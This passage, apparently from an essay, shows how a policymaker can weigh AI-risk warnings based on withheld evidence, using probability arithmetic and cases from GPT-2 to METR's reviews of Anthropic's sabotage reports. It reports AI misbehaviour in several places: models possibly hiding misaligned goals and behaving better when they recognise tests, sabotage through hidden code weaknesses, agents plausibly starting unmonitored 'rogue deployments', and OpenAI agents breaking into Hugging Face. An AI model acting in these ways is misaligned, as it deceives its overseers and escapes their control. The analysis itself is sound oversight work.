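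OpenAI released the full model that November, and its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The company had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and for phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords). It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat, and that determined people could copy such a model without its help. Outside researchers had already rebuilt GPT-2, at least in part, though OpenAI and MIRI researchers persuaded them not to release their version.

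The lack of visible misuse does not show that the warning was a false alarm. OpenAI made this report on the day it released the full model, so until then the public had only weaker versions. Withholding the full model therefore made the warning harder to test. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed, since criminals who write spam with a language model have no reason to announce it.

The absence of clear misuse of the smaller versions by November should have reassured the official only slightly. As a rough illustration, suppose he had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the full model would do serious harm. Suppose he also expected a 30 per cent chance of seeing clear misuse of the smaller versions by then if the full model would do serious harm, and a 5 per cent chance if it would not. Seeing none should have lowered his estimate from 10 per cent to between 7 and 8 per cent. He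 would have learned much more from the following years, when anyone could use the full model and later much better ones.

In February 2019, a careful reader could have accepted that GPT-2 was a real advance, since the evidence for that was public. That reader should have taken OpenAI's warning to mean that misuse was possible and that the company didn't know how likely it was. The warning gave no good reason to expect a flood of machine-written disinformation within months. OpenAI's approach improved once it said which signs would change its plans, because outsiders could then watch for them too.

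### Help with biological weapons

Since 2023, AI developers have said that their models might soon help people make biological weapons. In July 2023, Anthropic reported that it had spent more than 150 hours testing models with biosecurity experts. It said that, without safeguards, serious risks might arrive within two to three years. It did not publish the questions or answers that had worried the experts, because a list of the areas where a model helps most would also help an attacker.

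The developers' later claims were mostly cautious. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025, it said it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but had not established that it was. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Saying that a danger can't be ruled out is a much weaker claim than saying it exists, and newspaper readers can easily confuse the two.

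Critics thought the public evidence was thin. In January 2024 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, reported on an exercise in which teams planned a mock biological attack. Teams with access to a language model did not produce measurably more workable plans than teams with only the internet. In an online debate, one critic of the case for restricting openly available models argued that anyone who wants a law passed based on secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in reasoning, evidence and funding. The critic said such people should give their estimates of the total risk and of AI's share of it, say what would prove them wrong, and pay sceptics to work with them.

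A defender of the restrictions replied that secret evidence is normal in security, where laws often rest on what intelligence agencies know. Another participant answered that governments had also claimed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. More usefully, the defender pointed out that very little of his argument was secret. He set it out in steps. As far as he knew, only the first step, about what models without safeguards would soon be able to do, depended on information too hazardous to publish. Anyone could examine the others, including the claim that people can easily strip the safeguards from a model once its developer has published it. An official who hears a case like this can ask which step is secret and focus his doubts on it.

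He can also ask whether someone could test the secret step without revealing it. Hong and colleagues did something close to this in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of practical biology tasks that were safe in themselves. They randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

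These percentages correspond to about four people with AI and five without, so the trial can rule out a large effect more confidently than a small one. Suppose the true success rate without AI was 6.6 per cent. If AI had tripled it, to about 20 per cent, the chance of four or fewer successes among the 77 people with AI would be about 1 in 4,000. If AI had raised it by half, to about 10 per cent, the chance would be about 1 in 9. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though luck could explain that. The trial is therefore strong evidence that these models did not greatly improve what novices could do in a laboratory, but only weak evidence that they gave no help at all.

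The result is most relevant to the fear that a chatbot could make an untrained person competent. It doesn't cover later models or trained biologists, who may need help with only one difficult step. The two to three years in Anthropic's 2023 forecast ended between mid-2025 and mid-2026, so results from mid-2025 models test only the start of that period.

By 2023, experts had seen model answers that worried them, and the official had no reason to think they were lying. But a good written answer is not enough to succeed in a laboratory, where people also need practical skill. He could reasonably have supported inexpensive safeguards while doubting that novices were close to making a weapon. By 2025, the developers themselves were saying something similar.

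### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model only to selected organisations so they could use it to repair their software. The company described a few flaws that programmers had already fixed, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. More than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unfixed, and describing them would have shown criminals where to attack.

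This followed the usual practice among security researchers, who withhold details until a fix is ready. Anthropic also published cryptographic commitments to some of the undisclosed findings. Each commitment is a short code computed from a document. Once the document is published, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had exactly that text when it published the code. The code does not show that the flaw is real or serious, that a model found it without much human help, or that the other findings are as good.

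To support the larger number, Anthropic reported that human experts had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of them. If those reports were typical, most of the others were probably sound too. But Anthropic paid the experts and the public couldn't see the reports, so outsiders still had to trust the company on how it chose the 198.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests of Mythos Preview and published the results within days. The model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the institute's expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared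 with 16 for the next best model.

These results supported Anthropic's general claim that the model was a clear advance in offensive skill. They did not confirm the thousands of flaws, because the institute ran its own exercises instead of auditing Anthropic's list. The simulated network also lacked the active defenders and alarms that a well-run company would have, and the institute said it could not be sure the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

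A careful listener could have believed much of this claim even before the institute reported. Anthropic had an obvious interest in appearing to have a powerful model, but it had also made specific statements that many outsiders could soon check. These outsiders included the programmers who received the reports and the companies using the model. If most of the thousands of flaws had not been real, the people who wasted time on them would have had good reason to complain. The researcher in the official's example has given nobody a similar chance to prove her wrong.

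### Why four cases cannot give a success rate

The share of these warnings that proved true does not give the chance that the next one is true, partly because it depends on how each warning is worded. For example, people at the time could have taken OpenAI to mean that GPT-2 could be misused, which was true, or that it would flood the internet with lies that year, which would have been false.

The cases are also unusual because people could check them. Claims with short deadlines are more likely to be checkable than claims about systems that nobody has built. Details of software flaws can be published because they do less harm once programmers have repaired the flaws. A dangerous biological method has no such repair, so if a developer's secret evidence were as bad as it feared, it would probably still be secret. The hazards made public therefore look milder than hazards as a whole.

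Other gaps in the record make the people behind secret claims look more reliable than they are. Soares told MIRI's donors that the project had failed, but a less candid group could let a secret project lapse and say nothing. A company that privately frightens a minister with a bad argument leaves no public record either. Nobody knows how many cases of each kind are missing, so the official can't correct for them.

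Even a perfect record on claims like these, like a good record of forecasting AI capabilities, would be little help in judging whether a dangerous ability will lead to disaster. The Hong trial and the AI Security Institute's exercises measured only what people or models could do under set conditions. Mythos Preview's three complete attacks on a simulated network should make the official more confident when a developer says its next model is better at hacking. He would still have to judge separately whether anyone would use such a model to attack a country's hospitals, and how quickly the defenders would respond.

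## How much weight is lost when a warning is passed on?

People who must act on warnings about AI often hear them second-hand. An official who hears a researcher's warning may tell a minister, who tells a colleague, who mentions it at a meeting. None of them has seen the researcher's argument, and each may get the warning slightly wrong. Once enough people are repeating it, listeners may think that many experts reached the same conclusion independently.

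### Locke and Hume on long chains

Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, argued that testimony gets weaker the further it travels from the original witness. He took the idea from English law, which accepted a certified copy of a record as proof but not a copy of that copy. A credible man's account of what he knows is good evidence, a second man's report of that account is weaker, and a third man's report is weaker still. Locke complained that some people instead treated an old claim as certain because so many people had repeated it.

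Locke's rule was that "no probability can rise higher than its first original." If a claim rests on one witness, it becomes no more probable when hundreds of later writers cite him. Locke thought it would become less probable, because people misquote each other through passion, self-interest, carelessness or misunderstanding.

If every step in a chain of testimony weakens the evidence, most of ancient history seems to be in doubt. UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise* sets out this objection using Julius Caesar, whom readers today know about through a very long chain of writers, copyists and printers. If each step weakened the evidence, people would eventually have no good reason to believe that he existed. Hume answered that the steps are all of the same kind, because each depends on the honesty and care of printers and copyists. Someone who accepts one step should therefore have no difficulty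 with the next.

This may explain why people still believe in Caesar, but small risks of error add up when a claim is repeated many times. A better defence of ancient history is that copyists are very accurate and scholars can compare separate copies. If each copyist gets a simple fact right 99.9 per cent of the time, a chain of a hundred will deliver it correctly about 91 per cent of the time. One careless person who is right 90 per cent of the time is about as unreliable as that whole chain.

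People who pass on a spoken warning usually change it. An official may describe a researcher's warning from memory, a minister may shorten it for a memo, and the minister's colleague may simplify it further for people who know nothing about AI.

### What each link costs

Suppose each person in the chain says either that the systems are dangerous or that they are safe. The researcher gets this right 90 per cent of the time, whichever is true. Each person who passes the message on repeats what he heard 90 per cent of the time and accidentally reverses it the rest of the time.

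If the official's credence starts at 10 per cent and he hears the warning directly from the researcher, the likelihood ratio is 90/10, or 9, and his credence rises to 50 per cent. The minister hears the warning from the official. The official's message is correct if neither he nor the researcher made a mistake (0.9 × 0.9), or if both did and the second mistake cancelled the first (0.1 × 0.1). The total probability is 82 per cent, so the likelihood ratio is 82/18, or about 4.6. If the minister also started at 10 per cent, his credence should rise to only 34 per cent.

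A message that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss. The researcher's word is 40 percentage points better than that, and each relayer keeps 80 per cent of the advantage, so it shrinks to 32 points, then about 26. Counting the researcher as the first link, the accuracy after *n* links is:

½ + ½(0.8)ⁿ

| Links, including the researcher | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio | Credence, starting from 10% |
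|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9 | 50% |
| 2 | 82% | 4.6 | 34% |
| 3 | 76% | 3.1 | 26% |
| 4 | 70% | 2.4 | 21% |
| 5 | 66% | 2.0 | 18% |

These figures assume that mistakes are equally likely in both directions, that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, and that the hearer knows how long the chain is. The last assumption often fails. The minister may think the official spoke to the researcher when the official heard about her warning from someone else.

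A warning loses much less weight if the relayers are careful. If the researcher is still right 90 per cent of the time but each of the four relayers repeats her correctly 99 per cent of the time, the last hearer should reach 42 per cent instead of 18. Forwarding her written statement might achieve this. Better still, the last hearer can phone the researcher and ask what she said, which makes him the second person in the chain instead of the sixth.

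The kind of mistake also matters. If relayers sometimes forget to pass on a warning but never invent one, a warning that arrives is as strong as the researcher's original, because forgetting removes true and false warnings in the same proportion. Exaggeration is far more harmful. If each of the four relayers always repeats a warning but turns a reassurance into a warning 10 per cent of the time, the last hearer should reach a probability of only about 20 per cent.

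Several relayers can help if each spoke to the researcher separately. When two of them independently tell the minister that she gave a warning, he can be more confident that she did, and his credence should rise from 34 to 47 per cent. A third would raise it to just under 50 per cent, but no number of relayers could raise it above 50, the credence he would have if he had heard her himself. Locke's limit therefore holds, although he was too pessimistic in suggesting that repetition can only weaken a claim.

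### When the message itself changes

People who pass on a warning can also change its meaning. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at MIRI, published an account of a conversation in which she said Nate Soares had claimed that the pieces needed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) already existed. Soares remembered the conversation differently. In his account, Taylor had been arguing that AGI would not arrive in their lifetimes, and he had replied that she would need positive knowledge to be confident of that. For all anyone knew, he said, researchers had already published the missing ideas and someone only had to put them together.

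Taylor edited her text to make clear that he had not said this was likely. She explained that she had taken the remark as his actual belief because he had also talked about AI arriving within 20 years. She had also inferred that he knew what the pieces were, because she couldn't see how else he could tell they existed. He denied this too, and she corrected it.

Both were describing a conversation from years earlier without a recording, so outsiders can't be sure of the exact words. But the two versions would affect a listener very differently. "We can't rule out that the pieces exist" is a reason not to feel certain that AGI is far away. "The pieces exist" sounds like a discovery, and a listener who believed it might also think MIRI was keeping the discovery secret.

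Such a change is especially hard to notice when a speaker withholds her reasons. Anyone who knew Soares's argument could have worked out that he needed only the weaker claim. A minister who hears "the researcher says these systems are dangerous" has no argument to compare it with, so he can't tell whether she said "may be". He could ask the official for her exact words. One participant in the discussion of Taylor's account suggested that people reporting a conversation write that someone "said things which I interpreted to mean X", which at least tells readers where a mistake could have been made.

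Such changes are easier to catch when the original statement is public. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) began by reporting that staff had urged the government to slow AI down, but later quoted the narrower request. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that the signatories were not asking any company to slow down at that point. Readers could check these reports against the statement, which the minister cannot do with a private conversation.

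### Do followers add anything?

When several people agree with the researcher, the minister needs to know whether they would have agreed with her even if she were wrong. Goldman gave the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has already taken the guru's opinion into account learns nothing more from his followers' opinions, even if he has thousands of followers. A rumour also becomes no more credible when a fourth person repeats it, if all four believed what they heard without checking.

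Goldman showed this using likelihood ratios. The ratio for two people's agreement is the ratio for the first person's opinion multiplied by a second ratio:

P(second agrees | first warns, danger is real) / P(second agrees | first warns, danger is not real)

A blind follower always agrees, so this second ratio is 1/1 and changes nothing. Goldman pointed out that the follower does not need to agree every time. If he repeats 60 per cent of the guru's true claims and 60 per cent of the false ones, the ratio is still 1. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

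In the earlier example, 130 of the researcher's 400 warnings were true and 270 were false, so a warning took the official's credence to 32.5 per cent. If a colleague repeats 60 per cent of her warnings regardless of whether they are true, he repeats 78 true ones and 162 false ones, so the official's credence after hearing one from him is still 32.5 per cent.

Goldman described two ways in which a second person's agreement can add support to a claim. The second person may have reached the conclusion independently, for instance by running her own experiment. Or she may have listened to the first person's reasons, looked for objections and found that the objections failed. People who haven't seen the researcher's argument can't do the second, so their agreement adds support only if they have evidence of their own or some skill in judging when to trust her.

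The philosopher David Coady (not the C. A. J. Coady who criticised Hume) replied that followers may be good at choosing whom to follow. Suppose the colleague has worked with the researcher for years and can often tell whether she is tracking the truth. He repeats 80 per cent of her warnings when she is, but only 40 per cent when she isn't. Of the 130 true warnings, 100 come from cases where she tracks the truth, so he repeats 80 of these and 12 of the other 30. He also repeats 108 of the 270 false ones. So 92 of the 200 warnings he repeats are true, and the official's credence should rise to 46 per cent, although the colleague knows nothing about the systems themselves.

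Jennifer Lackey replied that people can depend on someone else for a belief and still use their own judgement. They may have good reasons to trust the source, watch for signs that she is mistaken and be ready to change their minds. Such people differ from the guru's followers, even if they all got the belief from the same person.

Both replies are compatible with Goldman's arithmetic, because in both cases the follower is more likely to agree when the claim is true. They show that outsiders shouldn't dismiss every follower as merely repeating the claim. But when the researcher withholds her argument, her followers have fewer chances to notice a mistake. And if they all admire her for the same famous prediction, their decisions to trust her may not be independent.

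John Pollock proposed that hearers treat experts' opinions as independent unless they have a reason not to. Goldman disagreed, because experts in the same field often learn from the same people, even if they never influence each other directly. His view seems right for AI risk, where many specialists have read the same essays, attended the same meetings and worked for the same few organisations. Goldman also thought that a small group could outweigh a larger one if its members were more reliable and more independent of one another.

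### Deference in AI safety and biosecurity

One member of effective altruism's biosecurity community complained that caution about information hazards had encouraged junior members to defer to senior ones without understanding their reasons. Even senior specialists disagreed about what was too dangerous to discuss, so newcomers found it hard to learn the limits. A researcher who commented on the complaint said newcomers tended to fixate on a short list of approved ideas, such as protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light.

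The complaint used powered respirators to show why this matters to governments. Supplying just 1 per cent of the world's population would cost about $40 billion, at $500 per respirator, and they would last about five years. To justify spending that much, advocates would need to explain which pathogens could cause an irrecoverable disaster and why ordinary equipment would fail, but some of those details may be too dangerous to publish. If ten advisers recommend the respirators to a minister, he may think all ten have examined the case when nine may only have heard that the tenth did.

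A grantmaker in the field agreed that the problem was real but thought information hazards were only part of it. Organisations also kept quiet because writing things up takes time and because they worried about donors and public relations. These obstacles are easier to remove than information hazards. Even advisers who can't discuss a dangerous pathogen can usually say who persuaded them.

People in these communities often advise one another to report both their own impression from the arguments they have examined and the view they hold after taking other people's opinions into account. Suppose a senior researcher puts the risk of a catastrophe at 70 per cent, while five junior colleagues would each say 10 per cent on the evidence they know. Out of respect for her, each colleague moves halfway and says 40 per cent. The six figures then average 45 per cent, whereas the six people's own impressions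 average 20 per cent. The first average is higher because it counts her opinion again, in part, through each colleague.

The colleagues can reasonably change their estimates, because if she knows something they don't, 40 per cent may be the better figure for each of them to act on. But someone else would be mistaken to add up their answers as though they were independent. Reporting their own impressions instead removes the most obvious double counting, although those impressions may also share a source, since all five may have read the same essay.

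An outsider can sometimes test for deference by checking whether people's opinions match those of the person they are thought to be copying. One critic suspected that well-known forecasters had leaned towards the expectations of Open Philanthropy, the large funder. Another participant replied that forecasters copying the funder should have made predictions much closer to its own. A 2020 report by one of the funder's researchers had predicted that training an AI model would cost $1 billion by 2025. In 2022, superforecasters predicted that the largest training runs in 2024 would cost $35 million. The critic thought they might instead have sensed that the funder preferred to hear disagreement in that direction, which is harder to test.

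### What the signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" show

The July 2026 statement raises the same problem on a much larger scale. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the public list of signatories on 28 July, when it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The full list included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nolan quoted Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, as saying that people ought to heed the warning when bitter rivals agree so strongly.

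How much the warning should worry the official depends almost entirely on how independent the signatories were. Suppose each signature multiplied his odds of a serious danger by 1.01. If all 1,134 were independent, they would multiply his odds by about 80,000 and raise his estimate of the probability from 10 per cent to 99.99 per cent. If everyone had followed one person, his estimate would hardly change.

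*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the letter in full. The signatories wrote that leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that there was a real risk of AI progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control it. An employee could agree with the first statement without having seen any automated research, because it concerns what the companies believe. Anthropic had also published research on the subject the month before, so staff at every company could have drawn on the same public document.

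Seventy signatories added comments, and some described what they had seen themselves. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first main stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that AI models were doing more of his team's work every month, including designing and analysing experiments, and that this had significantly sped up progress. Dawn Song, a research executive at Meta, cited tests in which AI systems found and exploited flaws in real software. Others relied on public news or expert opinion. One Meta data engineer cited a remark by the head of Google DeepMind and the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

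The first-hand comments are better evidence that AI is speeding up AI research than that people will lose control of it. Joseph himself wrote only that a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society". An Anthropic colleague did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish common knowledge that companies might need ways to coordinate. That is a good reason to sign, but it is not new evidence.

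thezvi thought the statement showed unmistakably that many employees expected AI research to accelerate soon and were terrified of what might follow. Some of the comments support this. But he also praised the wording for letting people sign without accepting any particular view of the risks, and this makes a signature less informative. Soares, whom he quoted, complained that readers might take "emerging risks" to mean today's security failures while signatories had the end of humanity in mind. As with the two detectives, people can sign the same sentence for very different reasons.

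The statement is strong evidence that more than a thousand people at competing companies support preparing to slow AI down, since each signatory knows their own views best. It is much weaker evidence of secret knowledge inside those companies. Most signatories gave no comment, and many gave no job title, so the official can't tell what they had seen. The list also includes recruiters and sales staff, who may have thought carefully about AI but are less likely to have run the experiments.

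He should also avoid counting the same person twice. Jacob Coxon was already on the July list when he left Anthropic with a warning of his own, so his later warning doesn't add a person to the total.

The official could learn more by asking signatories whether they would have signed knowing only what was already public. Thirty who say no, because of separate things they saw at different companies, might give him more evidence than a thousand who say yes.

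### Opinions missing from the count

Headcounts can also make a view look less common than it is when people who hold it keep it private. Someone who attended a private talk in 2018 later recalled that the hosts, about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it on AI, took seriously the possibility that very capable AI would arrive soon. They insisted on confidentiality because they feared others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was risky. This is one person's memory, and the attendee did not name the hosts, but their reason for secrecy is plausible.

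Published reports can also leave out private opinions. The report that predicted billion-dollar training runs gave a middle estimate of around 2050 for the arrival of AI as important as the Industrial Revolution. According to a participant in the same later discussion, many of the funder's staff expected it sooner. An outsider who assumed they all agreed with the report would have underestimated how worried they were.

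If 30 out of 100 specialists expect very capable AI soon, and 20 of those 30 keep quiet, outsiders will hear the view from 10 of the 80 who speak, or one in eight. Confidentiality may also make the count too high. People who found the 2018 hosts persuasive could have repeated the forecast as their own, and outsiders would have counted each of them as an independent source. Asking them where the opinion came from might not have helped, because they had promised not to say.

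## How much does someone who has seen the reasons add by vouching for them?

Most of the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" did not say what evidence they had seen. An inspector can be clearer about that. Suppose the researcher shows her secret argument to an outside scientist, who then tells the official, "I have seen the argument, and it holds." The official still hasn't read the argument, but he has now heard from someone who looked for mistakes and reports finding none.

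Hardwig discussed a similar kind of checking, in which a patient whose doctor sends him to a cardiologist asks other physicians in town which cardiologists are good. Hardwig described this as a chain of three people. A has good reasons for a claim, C has good reasons to think that A does, and B has good reasons to rely on C. In the case of the AI warning, A is the researcher, C is the scientist and B is the official.

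In Hardwig's view, B has "only extended and refined" his reliance on other people by consulting C. The official used to depend on the researcher's honesty and competence, and now he depends on the scientist's too. He may still be better off, because the scientist may be easier to judge. She may have inspected dozens of arguments before, some of which later became public, while the researcher may never have given a warning before. The scientist can also refuse to pass on a bad warning, unlike someone who simply repeats what they are told.

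### What an inspector can vouch for

Hardwig's physicians may know the cardiologist only by reputation, so they can vouch for her but not for her diagnosis. The scientist has read the argument and could vouch for any of three things: that the researcher is honest and ran the experiment she describes, that the evidence supports the conclusion, or that the conclusion is true and the systems are dangerous.

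When the scientist tells the official "I have seen the argument, and it holds," she is vouching for the argument's soundness. The official may think she is also vouching for the researcher's honesty and the truth of the conclusion. These are separate questions, because an honest researcher can make a bad argument, and a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The scientist probably can't tell from reading the argument whether the researcher invented the data. To find out, the scientist would have to look at the original records or repeat the experiment.

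Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with this conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had surveyed its staff and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

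Someone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would think that Anthropic's argument had passed inspection.

### How much each approval adds

Suppose the official thinks there is an even chance that the researcher's argument is sound. Suppose also that inspectors approve 90 per cent of sound arguments, and that 30 per cent of flawed arguments contain an error that everyone with the inspectors' background misses. Inspectors approve 90 per cent of the arguments with that kind of error and 10 per cent of the other flawed ones. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody has measured such rates for arguments about AI.

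Out of 200 arguments like this, 100 are sound and 100 are flawed. One inspector approves 90 of the sound ones. She also approves 27 of the 30 flawed ones that contain the shared error and 7 of the other 70 flawed ones. So 90 of the 124 arguments she approves, or 73 per cent, are sound.

The table shows what happens when more inspectors approve, assuming they make their other mistakes independently. The last column is for inspectors who share no errors and approve only 10 per cent of flawed arguments.

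| Approvals | Chance the argument is sound, if inspectors share an error | Chance the argument is sound, if inspectors are fully independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 90% |
| 2 | 76% | 99% |
| 3 | 77% | 99.9% |

If the inspectors share an error, the figure never rises much above 77 per cent. They can eventually weed out 70 of the 100 flawed arguments, but they treat the other 30 exactly like sound ones. The official is left with 100 sound arguments and 30 flawed ones that he can't tell apart, and 100/130 is about 77 per cent.

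This also limits how worried he should be about the systems. In the earlier example, the danger was 90 per cent likely if the argument was sound and 10 per cent likely if it was flawed. One approval would raise his probability of danger from 50 to 68 per cent, but a hundred approvals from similar inspectors would raise it only to about 72 per cent.

After one approval, the official should therefore look for an inspector with different training. If she notices the shared error as easily as any other, her approval will raise the chance that the argument is sound from 73 to 96 per cent. Approval from another inspector like the first would raise it only to 76 per cent. Approval from a less skilled inspector with different training would raise it to 88 per cent, if she approved 80 per cent of sound arguments and 30 per cent of flawed ones, whatever the flaw.

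A sceptical inspector's approval is also valuable because she rarely approves flawed arguments. Leaving shared errors aside, suppose she approves half of sound arguments and only 2 per cent of flawed ones. Her approval would raise the official's confidence that an argument is sound from 50 to 96 per cent, but her refusal would lower it only to 34 per cent, because she refuses so many sound arguments. A sympathetic inspector might approve 98 per cent of sound arguments and 50 per cent of flawed ones. Her approval would raise the official's confidence only to 66 per cent, but her refusal would lower it to 4 per cent. The official would learn little from a sceptic who never approves anything.

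### When the asserter chooses the inspectors

The researcher may not tell the official about every inspector she consulted. Suppose she asks five fully independent inspectors and tells him about one who approved. Almost any sound argument would get approval from at least one of the five, but so would 41 per cent of flawed ones, so the approval should raise his estimate that the argument is sound to 71 per cent instead of 90. If he learned that the other four had refused, he should conclude that the argument was almost certainly flawed. She could also mislead him with a single inspector by choosing one she expected to be sympathetic.

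A company's contract with an inspector may let it veto her report. The veto does not in itself make her approval less convincing. If an official knows that the company consulted only one inspector, and she approves, he would have seen her approval with or without the veto. The veto does make her approval less convincing if he doesn't know how many other inspectors the company silenced.

It can also tempt an inspector to soften her conclusions. If the inspectors with the shared error approved half of the cases they would otherwise have refused, so that companies would let them publish, one approval would raise the official's estimate to 59 per cent instead of 73. An inspector may also soften her conclusions unintentionally, because someone who needs a company's agreement on every sentence can gradually adopt its views.

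One safeguard is to name the inspectors before they start. If the official knows that a scientist is reviewing the argument and her report never appears, he can ask what happened to it. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's March 2026 review, but it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

Anthropic has published reports on the risk of its models committing sabotage, meaning that a model acts on its own in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. For example, it might hide a weakness in code or spoil safety research. METR read the full versions and published its own assessments.

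METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low. METR read the report and an internal Anthropic review, and interviewed key employees. It also looked for signs that the company was hiding problems, for example by asking whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to an opening checklist of important assumptions.

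METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers had some assurance that the company had not altered the rest of the text. Only two redacted items were material to METR's assessment: an estimate of how far Anthropic had scaled up the computing used to train Opus 4, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR relied on redacted information when it agreed that the low risk extended to Opus 4.1. Readers know that they can't check this step themselves.

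METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* of March 2026 dealt with Claude Opus 4.6. The public version of Anthropic's report had five redactions, and METR assessed them using the same four tests as before:

1. what kind of material Anthropic had cut, and how much
2. whether METR accepted the reasons Anthropic gave in public
3. whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency
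4. whether any of the cuts mattered to METR's disagreements with the report

Anthropic said it made four of the five cuts to protect intellectual property and the fifth for public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and thought Anthropic should have given operational security as a second reason for the safety cut. It judged that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed the company somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm. The redacted information did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

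The official can conclude that the five redacted passages probably don't contain the central part of Anthropic's case. But Anthropic also withheld other material. METR had asked more than two dozen questions, and some of Anthropic's private answers never appeared in its report. METR did not assess whether the company should have published them.

These answers led METR to drop two minor issues and downgrade another from significant to minor. The downgraded issue was whether some training tasks had rewarded the model for seeking power. Anthropic gave METR more results from its automated scans for such tasks and admitted that the scans had failed on 4 per cent of the training tasks. A basic check by its staff had found that the unscanned tasks seemed no more worrying than the rest. METR reported both the failure and the check, so readers can see why it became less concerned, although they can't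 examine the tasks.

Other private answers counted against Anthropic. The company told METR that one experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated how well Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. If METR had announced only that the argument held, the official would not have learned about either effect.

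Anthropic also revised its report after reading the first draft of METR's review, and METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from the review. Revision can improve an argument, but it makes the final version poor evidence of how carefully the company reasons without help. METR published reviews of both versions of the report and recommended that readers use its review of the earlier one.

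In the March review, METR graded fifteen of Anthropic's claims. It agreed with ten, mostly agreed with four and marked one "Uncertain". The uncertain claim was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals (goals its developers did not intend) from Anthropic's tests. METR thought the model could probably recognise some test situations as artificial and might behave better in them than elsewhere. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, so it suspected there might be more.

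METR still agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anyone could observe this, so an official who had already taken those weeks into account should not count them again when he hears that METR agrees. Someone deciding whether to release the model would not have had this evidence.

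The official can use the grades to decide what to ask next. If Anthropic says that its next model is safe, he can ask whether it has found a better way to tell when a model is behaving well only because it recognises a test. He can also use the grades to judge METR. If someone later discovered that Opus 4.6 had hidden misaligned goals, METR would deserve some credit for doubting the claim that it had none, but less for agreeing that the overall risk was very low.

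### Access, money and control over redactions

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge.

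METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public evidence it could disclose, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. An official can't verify that statement, but if it turned out to be false, METR would risk its reputation with every company and government that uses its work.

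METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a shorter investigation, which covered the incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee contracted to METR spent six days at OpenAI's premises. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice after the team raised questions about the data and pointed out that some was missing. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, and eventually shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what its agents had done.

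OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. METR stated that OpenAI had made no other redactions important to the report's conclusions. OpenAI had also agreed at the start that the team could describe the general terms of its access. OpenAI published its own report on the incident as well, but METR had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims, so the official should not treat METR's investigation as vouching for it.

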